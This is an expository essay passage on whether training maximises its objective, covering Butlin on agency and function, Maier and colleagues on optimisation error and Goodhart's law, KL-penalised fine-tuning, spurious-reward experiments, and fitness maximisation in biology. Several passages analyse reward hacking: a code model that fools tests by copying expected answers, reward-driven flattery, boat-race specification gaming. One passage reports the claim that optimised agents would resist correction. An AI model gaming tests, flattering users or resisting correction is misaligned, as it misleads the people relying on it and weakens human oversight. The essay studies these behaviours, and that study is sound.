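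According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin later reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Chatbots tuned in this way count as agents, with the reservation that their training covers single prompts rather than conversations, while untuned chatbots are borderline. A model that learns by running a program, reading the error message and trying again would more clearly be an agent, because its outputs affect its later inputs throughout training.

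Both kinds of training can also shape a single habit. Suppose a customer-service model asks for an order number before it looks into a complaint. It may ask because human staff do in its pre-training text, which would make it like the network that copies DQN. Or it may ask because reinforcement learning rewarded the conversations in which it did. The rewards could have played a part even if the probability of asking was 0.9 both before and after reinforcement learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural selection can keep acting on a trait that a whole population shares, by removing harmful mutations as they arise. Rewards might likewise have kept the probability at 0.9 when other updates would have lowered it.

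Butlin allows that systems become agents gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of what they do. Whether a language model is acting as an agent could therefore differ from one sentence it writes to the next, and nobody can determine it from a list of its training methods.

Reinforcement learning may also change what a model's words are for. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words refer to nothing, so pre-training alone doesn't plausibly give a model functions that concern the world. Butlin and Viebahn similarly argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that a pre-trained model's outputs don't have the function of describing anything, but that they may have that function once the model is tuned for correctness.

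### Flies, small dark things and rewards

A history of selection often fits several descriptions of what selection favoured. In philosophers' standard example, a frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at lead pellets that move across its view. Where its ancestors lived, nearly all small, dark, moving things were flies, and flies were food. The snap's function could therefore be to catch flies, small dark things or food, and whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake depends on which it is. Some philosophers choose food, because only food helped the ancestors to survive. Others choose small dark things, because the frog's eye can't detect anything more specific.

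The same problem arises for a model that learns to write code. Developers set it tasks, an automated grader runs tests on each program, and programs that pass earn a reward. If the tests are good, solving the task, passing the tests and earning reward nearly always go together. But a program that merely contains the expected answers would pass the tests without solving the task. That program is a failure if the model's function is to solve tasks, but a success if its function is to pass the tests.

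The reward multiplies each update, so a wrong program that passes the grader strengthens the behaviour that produced it as much as a correct program would. Training therefore selects directly for passing, and for solving the task only as a way to pass. This doesn't settle whether training selects for satisfying the grader or for earning reward, because the grader supplies the reward. It also doesn't show that the trained model tries to earn reward. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that even in natural agents, the signal that updates the agent differs from what the agent tries to achieve.

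On Neander's definition, the heart's function is its own contribution to fitness. The parts of a model likewise contribute to reward in different ways. A habit of checking unusual inputs may have survived training because it caught bugs, and a habit of copying expected answers because it fooled the tests. Both habits raised the reward, but the first has the function of catching bugs and the second has the function of fooling tests. We can't tell which of these habits a model has just from knowing that training rewarded the whole model for passing the tests.

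### Designers and duplicates

A trained network is also an artefact, and artefacts usually get their functions from people. A laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers intended it to be. Dretske claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must come from learning and nothing artificial can. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in neural networks. Nobody chose the particular pattern by which AlexNet recognises pandas, so a designer's plan can't explain the details of that pattern as it explains those of a trackpad.

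The developers' intentions might still matter indirectly. Millikan's theory includes derived functions, which new traits inherit from the mechanism that produced them. Roloff defends their use for traits that appear during an organism's life in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Applied to AI, the training program has the function its developers gave it, and the habits it produces would inherit that function. A habit of fooling the tests would then be a malfunction, whereas on the direct account it does what training selected it for. Similarly, if thumbs-up clicks strengthened ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, the flattery did what the clicks rewarded but failed by OpenAI's standard.

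Another objection is that history can't matter if two systems are identical now. Philosophers imagine a "Swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. The AI equivalent is a network whose randomly generated weights happen to match DQN's exactly. Both networks would take the key in every game, but on this account only DQN would have the goal of a high score.

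This is a reasonable result if functions explain why something exists. DQN prefers the key because that preference led to points, while the random file prefers it by luck. But this difference doesn't help predict what the two networks will do next, because they will do the same thing. Butlin objects that theories based on a system's present reasoning can't easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before it responds. Behavioural tests can, though, because an experimenter can disturb a game and see whether DQN recovers. When deciding whether a system is safe to use, its history is useful mainly as a clue to how it works now.

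A history of selection can therefore give a trained system a standard of success, as it does for a heart, which pumps well or badly without representing blood or trying to move it. Evidence that a system represents its standard has to come from the system itself. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that an internal pattern that mirrors something in the world isn't enough, because such matches are easy to find, and that the system must also use the match in a way that explains its success. For a network that takes the key, researchers would have to find something inside it that corresponds to the chest, then show that changing it makes the network take the coin.

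## Whether training reaches the best score on its objective

A model that training selected for a high score may still fall short of the best score, just as a heart can pump badly. So the second of the four premises, that the search succeeds, needs its own evidence. People who accept that premise may mean that training reaches the best possible score, or only that it gets close.

### Three sources of error

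The strict version of this claim is the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. As Maier and colleagues define it, the assumption holds if no possible function from inputs to outputs would have a lower average loss than the trained model in the situations that arise after release. This standard is demanding because the comparison includes functions that the network couldn't represent with any setting of its parameters, and because the loss is measured in real use.

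The helpline formula could fall short of this standard for three reasons. Waiting times also depend on the time of day, which the formula ignores because it only multiplies the number of callers by θ. The training data held a single record, perhaps from an unusually slow afternoon. An engineer might stop training after two steps, when θ has reached only 2.28. Maier and colleagues call the resulting losses approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error, respectively.

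Suppose that a larger model and its rivals have these average losses in real use:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best function of any kind | 0.05 |
| Best setting of this network's parameters | 0.07 |
| Setting that best fits the training data | 0.10 |
| Setting that training produced | 0.12 |

The approximation error is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02, the estimation error is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, and the optimisation error is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. These add up to the shortfall of 0.07. No model could avoid the remaining 0.05, because two callers in identical situations may still wait different lengths of time.

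Maier and colleagues argue that none of the three errors disappears in practice. Bigger networks can approximate more functions, but only an infinitely large one would be guaranteed to match the best function. Real datasets are finite and often biased, and computing budgets are limited. A model can also change the situations in which it is used, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like. The paper leaves this effect out of its calculation.

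The optimisation error can be negative, although the paper states that all three errors are zero or more. The setting that best fits the training data may not be the best one in real use, so training that stops before reaching it can produce a better model. The approximation and estimation errors can't be negative, because each one subtracts the lowest loss available in its comparison.

In the helpline example, suppose callers wait 2.5 minutes on average for each person ahead of them, so someone with 2 callers ahead waits 5 minutes. Fitting the single record exactly gives θ = 3 and a prediction of 6 minutes, which adds ½ × 1² = 0.50 to the lowest possible loss. Stopping at θ = 2.28 gives a prediction of 4.56 minutes, which adds ½ × 0.44², or about 0.10. The optimisation error is therefore about 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40.

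Other definitions avoid this problem. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) measures the optimisation gap on the training data, where by definition nothing can score better than the best fit. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) describes the optimisation error as the effect of approximate optimisation on performance with new data, and that effect can be positive or negative.

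The total shortfall still can't be negative, because it is the gap between the trained model and the best function of all. But a single non-zero error doesn't necessarily disprove the assumption, although Maier and colleagues say it does, because errors can cancel. If the engineer had stopped at exactly θ = 2.5, a negative optimisation error would have cancelled the estimation error. Such a coincidence is very unlikely with billions of parameters, so the paper's conclusion that real models miss the optimum still holds.

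### Whether near-success is enough

An obvious objection is that it was already clear, without a proof, that trained models are imperfect. People who say that training succeeds usually mean that it gets close enough for the job, which can be true even when all three errors are above zero. For example, a calculator that is wrong in the ninth decimal place fails the strict assumption, but the error is too small for its owner to notice.

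The objection is right about the strict assumption, but a model that is close to optimal on average can still fail seriously. An extra loss of 0.01 could mean 0.01 in every conversation, or 100 in one conversation out of 10,000 and nothing in the rest. The difference would matter a great deal to the owner of a customer-service model if the rare conversation were one in which it revealed another customer's address. The three errors are averages, so they can't distinguish these cases. They also leave out any mismatch between the training objective and the intended purpose. Maier and colleagues point out that a model could be nearly optimal on its objective and still be arbitrarily far from what its developers wanted.

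We also can't tell from a shortfall what a model is aiming at, because its errors might come from pursuing a different goal, pursuing the intended one badly, or having no goal. The paper notes that some researchers call the gap between the trained model and the best one "inner misalignment", but Hubinger and colleagues introduced that term for the narrower case of a network whose own objective differs from the training objective.

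### From imperfect training to loss of control

Maier and colleagues' argument starts from the failure of the assumption that training reaches the best score on its objective, and ends with a call to limit how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. The next step is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. Suppose developers could rank a huge number of possible models by training score and keep the top tenth, then the top thousandth, and so on. At some point, a higher score might no longer mean a better model.

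The paper reports theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi on when this happens. It depends on whether extreme values are more common in the models' true quality or in the gap between score and quality. In an example where customer ratings are the score, benign Goodhart occurs if models differ greatly in quality and ratings are never far wrong, so the top-rated models are the best ones. Weak Goodhart occurs if quality varies little but a few models gain a lot from flattery. Those models then get the top ratings, and stricter selection stops helping. In strong Goodhart, stricter selection makes the chosen models worse, as it might if flattery also got in the way of solving problems.

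Maier and colleagues consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a score leaves out so much of what people care about. They add that strongly optimised AI agents would tend to preserve themselves, gather resources and resist correction, until people lost control of them. They propose stopping optimisation early or restricting what the model can represent.

Little of this depends on training falling short of its objective. Goodhart's law applies only when the score differs from the intended purpose, and the two would differ even if training reached the best possible score. Estimation error contributes, because a finite dataset is an imperfect stand-in for real use. But optimisation and approximation errors reduce the danger, since the theorems concern ever stronger selection for the score, and the proposed remedy is to make those two errors larger. In one of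 the paper's examples, the fault lay in the objective, and a boat-racing program scored very well on it by circling endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

The argument also needs the discrepancy to have the more extreme values. Maier and colleagues concede that nobody can check this, because no formula exists for what developers really want. This uncertainty makes the strong case possible but not the default, and the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions. The last step assumes that the systems are agents and that many different goals would lead them to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The paper cites work by Thorstad and by Southan, Ward and Semler that disputes how inevitable this is. All of these premises may be true, but none of them follows from the claim that no trained model is perfect.

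### When the best policy does not earn the most reward

The Goodhart argument is about what happens when developers raise a score as far as they can, which they often choose not to do in post-training. They may penalise a language model for drifting away from the model they started with, and this penalty changes which policy is best.

Let π(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, q(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The penalised objective is

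average reward under q − β × KL(q, π).

KL(q, π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained model favours responses that used to be rare. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

q*(y) = π(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the objective turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(q, q*). The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second part is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the only best policy.

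Suppose that before training, a model answers a customer's question vaguely with probability 0.9 and clearly with probability 0.1, and that a vague answer gets a reward of 0 and a clear one a reward of 1. With β = 1, the vague answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the clear answer 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27. The clear answer's share is 0.27/1.17, or about 23%, so a model that reached the best possible score on this objective would still be vague 77% of the time. Its score would be 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model. A model that always answered clearly would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of ln 10 = 2.30, for a score of −1.30.

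With β = 0.1, the clear answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,203, and its share is over 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore brings the best policy close to maximum reward. But with any positive β, a response that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, because its weight is a multiple of its starting probability.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula back to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s. It also gives an equivalent description, in which training brings the model as close as possible to a fixed target distribution. This description fits the example better than reward maximisation does, because the target with β = 1 is a model that is clear 23% of the time. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that a learning algorithm can do very well on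 a penalised objective without doing as well as possible on reward alone. Sutton and Barto's statement that the agent always learns to maximise its reward is therefore false of this kind of training, even when training works perfectly.

In some experiments, developers remove the penalty by setting β to zero, so the objective measures only reward. Even then, the starting model can matter more than the reward.

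### Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. The researchers varied only what earned a reward of 1, then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model had solved 49.4% of them.

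| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in the requested box | 13.8 |

The random reward averages 0.5 whatever the model writes, so the untrained model already had the best possible score. Training on this reward still improved its mathematics almost as much as training on correct rewards did. The improvement from the incorrect reward is nearly as surprising, because that reward went only to answers that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still encouraged mostly sound reasoning.

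The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also gained from incorrect rewards, but random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. The effect was also smaller on harder and newer problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

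Part of the explanation is that the Qwen mathematics models already tended to write Python code in their answers before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

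Shao and colleagues then tested whether the coding habit caused the gains. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still raised its score on MATH-500, so the coding habit can't be the whole explanation.

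### Why random rewards could help

GRPO rewards answers that score above the group average and penalises those that score below it. With random rewards, it penalises right answers as often as it rewards them, so the effects cancel out on average. Random rewards must therefore have helped for some reason other than most of the rewarded answers happening to be right.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule that stops GRPO from changing any probability too much in one round. Clipping typically prevents further increases in a word's probability once it has grown by 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. Its limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over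 many rounds, this difference could favour whatever the model already tended to do.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of words and word fragments, and the model often improved without clipping. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without it, although some of their runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO and a related method could push performance either up or down under random rewards, while simpler algorithms left it flat. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO also favoured options that were likely at the start. That is good evidence that GRPO has a bias of its own, even if clipping isn't the main reason for the gains in mathematics.

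Chen and colleagues instead propose that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. In support, they report gains for a stronger version of Llama and for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. But in their formula, the expected damage from random rewards equals all the reinforcement that accurate rewards would have given to correct answers. The formula could explain why random rewards disrupt strong models less, but it leaves no average reinforcement that would improve them.

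Wu and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen most of the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems in a set published later. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that certain layers of the network switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

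The score measured before training may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training when they removed the standard chat formatting from its prompts, and that much of its apparent improvement from training only brought it up to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reasoning gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed those from better prompting alone.

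Memorisation can't explain all the gains from random rewards, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more selective data. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average and the earlier version's rose by 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier version 0.6. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models.

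The most striking run in that experiment went from 13.5% to 80%, but it was the best of 16. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, but choosing the best run by its test score uses that information. The averages better show the effect of random rewards, and they are modest. They are consistent with *Mirage or Method?*, which finds that such odd results depend on whether the pre-trained model is already strong at the task.

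These experiments weaken the common argument that a rise in test score shows the reward worked, because random rewards also raise some models' scores. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends training a second copy of the model on meaningless rewards as a control. If a new reward raises a model's score by 22 points and a random one raises it by 21, nearly all of the improvement came from the starting model and the algorithm.

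## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Biologists have a similar dispute about whether natural selection maximises fitness. Behavioural ecologists, who study how evolution shapes what animals do, often assume in their textbooks that it does, but population geneticists, who calculate how genes spread, mostly doubt it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes both sides in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) and argues that "maximise" has at least four meanings in this debate.

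### Four meanings of maximisation

In simple models, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have, and a population's mean fitness is the average over all its members. A claim about maximisation can concern either the mean or the individual. It can also concern either the equilibrium, where gene frequencies stop changing, or the direction of change before that. Birch combines these two distinctions:

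| | At equilibrium | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the fittest form available | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

The claims about mean fitness come from the fitness landscape, a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the landscape stands for a mix of gene frequencies, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Natural selection supposedly pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, though perhaps not the highest one. The claims about individuals resemble claims in economics. Behavioural ecologists treat an animal as if it were choosing the best option available,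 without assuming that it reasons.

Birch argues in a companion paper, *Fitness maximization*, that none of the four claims implies another. A population could move uphill whenever it moved and still come to rest halfway up a slope. It could also stay on any peak it started on, yet wander aimlessly if it started elsewhere. So a claim about equilibrium doesn't imply one about the direction of change, or vice versa, whether the claims concern individual or mean fitness. Two examples show that claims about mean fitness and claims about individual fitness don't imply each other either.

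### Selection that lowers mean fitness

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose that the payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Individuals meet at random, and offspring behave as their parents did. If 90% of the population cooperate, the average payoffs are

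cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

whole population: 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89.

Defectors leave more offspring, so cooperators make up only 2.43/2.89, or 84%, of the next generation, and mean fitness falls to 2.82. If c is the proportion of cooperators, a defector's fitness exceeds a cooperator's by 1 + c, so c falls every generation. Mean fitness is 1 + 3c − c², which falls whenever c falls. Eventually everyone defects and mean fitness is 1, its lowest possible value.

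Yet every individual in this final population is doing as well as it can, because a lone cooperator among defectors would get nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual could do better by changing only its own behaviour. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) cites the prisoner's dilemma as a case where individuals maximise their fitness but the population doesn't.

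### A peak where few individuals are the fittest

Sickle-cell anaemia is the opposite case. Everyone has two copies of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One copy of the sickle variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose that in a region with malaria, a person's fitness is 0.9 with no sickle copies, 1 with one and 0.2 with two.

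While the variant is rare, nearly every sickle copy sits beside a normal one, so its carriers do well and it spreads. As it becomes common, more children inherit two copies. If q is the variant's frequency and people mate at random, the average fitness that goes with each kind of copy is

sickle: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q

normal: (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 1 = 0.9 + 0.1q.

These are equal when q is 1/9, or about 11%, and the frequency stops changing there. At that point 79.0% of people have no sickle copy, 19.8% have one and 1.2% have two. Mean fitness is 0.911, which is higher than at any other frequency, so the population is at a peak of Wright's landscape. But only about a fifth of its members have the fittest type, which is one sickle copy. Selection can't spread that type to everyone, because when both parents have one sickle copy, on average only half of their children do.

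In the prisoner's dilemma, the claim about individuals at equilibrium is true and the claim about mean fitness is false, while the reverse is true for the sickle-cell variant. Birch points out that the claims can both be true if they concern different timescales, with mean fitness peaking in the short run and individuals reaching their best form much later.

### Why recombination breaks hill-climbing

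The sickle-cell population climbs to its peak because the model assumes one gene, random mating, types that differ only in survival, and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each type is. Mathematicians proved in 1959 that, under those assumptions, mean fitness reliably rises and stable equilibria are peaks. Birch warns that the result no longer holds in general if we relax any of these assumptions.

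The statistician Patrick Moran gave the best-known demonstration that natural selection doesn't always maximise mean fitness, in a 1964 analysis of a model with two genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists his three results. Mean fitness doesn't depend on gene frequencies alone. The points where a population stops changing are not, in general, peaks or other level points of mean fitness. Mean fitness can also fall from one generation to the next.

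The cause is recombination, the reshuffling of genes during sexual reproduction. In a hypothetical moth population, one gene makes the wings dark or pale, and another makes the moth rest on dark or pale bark. For simplicity, each moth has one copy of each gene. A moth that matches its bark has a fitness of 1. Birds eat half of the mismatched moths, so those have a fitness of 0.5. At first, half of the moths are dark and rest on dark bark, and the other half are pale and rest on pale bark, so mean fitness is 1.

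Half of all matings are between the two kinds. Their offspring take each gene from either parent at random, so half of those offspring, a quarter of the whole generation, are mismatched. Mean fitness drops to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The genes for dark wings and for dark bark are each still at 50%, which illustrates Moran's point that gene frequencies don't determine mean fitness. Birds then remove half of the mismatched moths, but mating produces more. In the next generation 32% are mismatched, and mean fitness is 0.84. As long as the two matching kinds stay equally common, the mean keeps falling towards 0.82, even though selection favours the matching moths in every generation.

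A point on Wright's map therefore has no single height when genes interact. Selection spreads a gene if its current carriers do better on average than other individuals, but a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it with different genes. The population can then stop changing at a point that isn't a peak, which is a worse problem for hill-climbing than getting stuck on a low peak.

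Recombination isn't always a handicap, though. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) proves that, in an infinite population where the effects of genes simply add up, sexual reproduction raises mean fitness more efficiently than asexual reproduction. The handicap comes from interactions such as the one between wing colour and bark.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

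The "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930 by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, seems to contradict these examples. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely values are spread and can't be negative, so many biologists thought Fisher had proved that selection never lowers mean fitness.

The theorem is false in general on that old reading, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Fisher probably never meant it that way. Birch notes that Fisher constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) reports that in 1941 Fisher denied ever having written about how mean fitness evolves.

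The new reading comes from George Price, who reconstructed Fisher's proof in 1972 and is also known for a general equation for evolutionary change. It relies on the average effect of a gene, which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if a random individual received one more copy. The theorem describes how mean fitness would change if gene frequencies shifted but these average effects stayed as they were. In a model with separate generations,

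partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness.

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that we can account for by adding up average effects. In the prisoner's dilemma population, which has only two inherited types, it is the whole variance:

0.9 × (2.7 − 2.89)² + 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.89)² = 0.325.

Dividing by 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.112. The share of defectors rises by 5.9 percentage points and each defector has 1.9 more offspring than a cooperator, which gives the same figure, so the theorem gives this part of the change exactly. It doesn't cover the effect of everyone now meeting more defectors, which lowers the fitness of both types and takes 0.187 off the mean. The total change is 0.112 − 0.187 = −0.075, so mean fitness falls from 2.89 to 2.82.

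Biologists still disagree about whether the +0.112 is the effect of natural selection. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), the biologist Alan Grafen argues that it is. Selection works without foresight, so Grafen excludes later changes in what each type is worth. He also points out that mating can change a population's average even when every type is equally fit and there is no selection, as happened in the moths' first generation.

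Birch replies that selection itself often changes the average effects. Selection made defectors more common, which lowered everyone's fitness, so it is odd to count only the gain as an effect of selection. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, had suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, where an organism's "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch answers that this environment can't stay constant while selection changes the genes that make it up. The restricted claim therefore applies only where average effects stay the same anyway, and biologists already knew that mean fitness rises in those cases.

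This disagreement is partly about definitions. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* presents the theorem as essentially a proposal for how to define "fitness" and "due to natural selection". Frank compares Fisher's approach to isolating gravity as a force on a body whose path also depends on friction and other constraints, and recommends understanding both points of view. But the comparison supports Birch on the question of maximisation. Selection's direct contribution can be positive in every generation while mean fitness falls to its minimum, just as gravity pulls a hot-air balloon downwards while it rises.

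Some defenders of the theorem accept this. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, discusses a population much like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfishness spreads and average fitness declines. Gardner argues that the population geneticists refuted only the idea that organisms evolve for the good of the species. On this view, individuals still look designed to maximise their own fitness, and anyone who treats them that way will correctly predict that selfishness spreads. This defence gives up both claims about mean fitness and relies on the claims about individuals.

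### The streetcar theory

Sickle-cell anaemia is an obvious difficulty for those claims, since four fifths of the population don't have the fittest type. The biologist Peter Hammerstein answered in 1996 that evolution hasn't finished. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar, which makes several temporary stops before its final one. The details of inheritance strongly affect the temporary stops, but a new mutation can set the streetcar moving again.

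Suppose a mutation produced a version of the haemoglobin gene that protected against malaria and never caused anaemia, whichever other copy of the gene a person carried. Its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population whose mean fitness was 0.911, so its frequency would at first grow by about 10% per generation. Eventually everyone could have the fittest type. Hammerstein argued that the end point of this process is always a Nash equilibrium, where each individual has the best form available given what the others do.

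This supports the claim about individuals at equilibrium, as long as "equilibrium" means the final stop. It doesn't show that populations usually get there, because the right mutation has to arise and the conditions that favour it have to last. Birch cites the biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect a population that has recently colonised a new habitat to be near a temporary stop. Reaching the final stop also depends heavily on mutation as well as selection, because selection alone would leave the sickle-cell population where it is.

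### Formal Darwinism

Grafen's project, called Formal Darwinism, sought a result that doesn't depend on mutation. It connects the mathematics of gene frequencies to the mathematics economists use for choosing the best option from a list. Grafen defines two conditions:

- There is scope for selection if some inheritable quantity, real or hypothetical, would change its average by the next generation. This is the case whenever individuals differ in fitness.
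- There is potential for positive selection if selection would favour some form on the list, were it present.

Grafen proved that, without mutation and under some further assumptions, both conditions are absent if and only if every individual has the best form on the list. Birch shows that this doesn't mean individuals maximise fitness at equilibrium, because the absence of both conditions isn't the same as an equilibrium. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, for example, gene frequencies have stopped changing, but there is still scope for selection because people differ in fitness.

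In a population where everyone has exactly one sickle copy, all are equally fit and have the best type, so neither condition is present. After one round of random mating, a quarter have no sickle copy and a quarter have two, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775, and selection starts to reduce the variant from 50% towards 11%. Grafen has discussed such cases, and Birch quotes Grafen's concession that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links" between selection and optimality.

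The theorems also don't establish that populations move towards the best form, because they are equally consistent with endless cycles, like that of throat colours in side-blotched lizards. Okasha and Paternotte add that the theorems would remain true even if genetic obstacles kept most organisms far from their best form. They suggest using the theorems instead to work out what any satisfactory definition of fitness must be like.

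### The success of optimality models

Behavioural ecologists can reply that their method works. They calculate the best form and compare it with real organisms. For example, a biologist might work out how many eggs a bird should lay, given that chicks in larger broods get less food, and then count eggs in nests. If the birds lay fewer than predicted, the model may be missing something, such as the effect of a large brood on the parents' chances of surviving the winter.

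Gardner admits the idea that organisms are entirely optimal is plainly false, but calls the research programme based on it hugely successful. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) explains that researchers can work out what would be best for an animal without believing that the animal has achieved it. The calculation needs only an assumption about what counts as best, which evolutionary theory supplies.

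The method still depends on what Grafen named the phenotypic gambit. Researchers don't know the genes behind most traits in most species, so they bet that they can explain a trait without knowing them. Birch thinks the bet is reasonable for producing hypotheses worth testing. It isn't enough to know that those hypotheses are true, because a model of this kind would give the wrong answer for any trait inherited like malaria resistance, and nobody could tell from the model alone.

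The track record is evidence that genetic obstacles are often small. Okasha and Paternotte find that inference plausible, and say that the models' success, rather than Grafen's theorems, then justifies using them. The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers obtained it. A model that fits the nests the first time is better evidence that birds lay the best number of eggs than one that fits after three rounds of adjustment, because a biologist who keeps adding drawbacks and benefits can make many different numbers come out best.

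### When an organism is like an agent

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when biologists are justified in describing organisms as agents with goals. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha's main condition is unity of purpose, which means an organism's different traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. A cactus can meet this condition without a mind. Its spines keep animals from eating it, and if its other traits also evolved because they helped it survive and reproduce, we can usefully treat the whole plant as pursuing fitness.

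Some genes break this unity. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, have their own genes, and in most plants these pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. In some species, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. This can increase the number of seeds that carry those genes, but the plant's other genes, which normally pass through both seeds and pollen, can then pass only through seeds. We can explain the lack of pollen as serving the mitochondrial genes, but not as serving the whole plant.

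Wilson objects that a strict version of the condition would exclude almost every organism, because most contain some genes of this kind. Wilson adds that people also have conflicting goals, and we still count them as agents. It seems better to treat unity as a matter of degree. A plant with one such gene is still agent-like in how it grows roots and repels insects.

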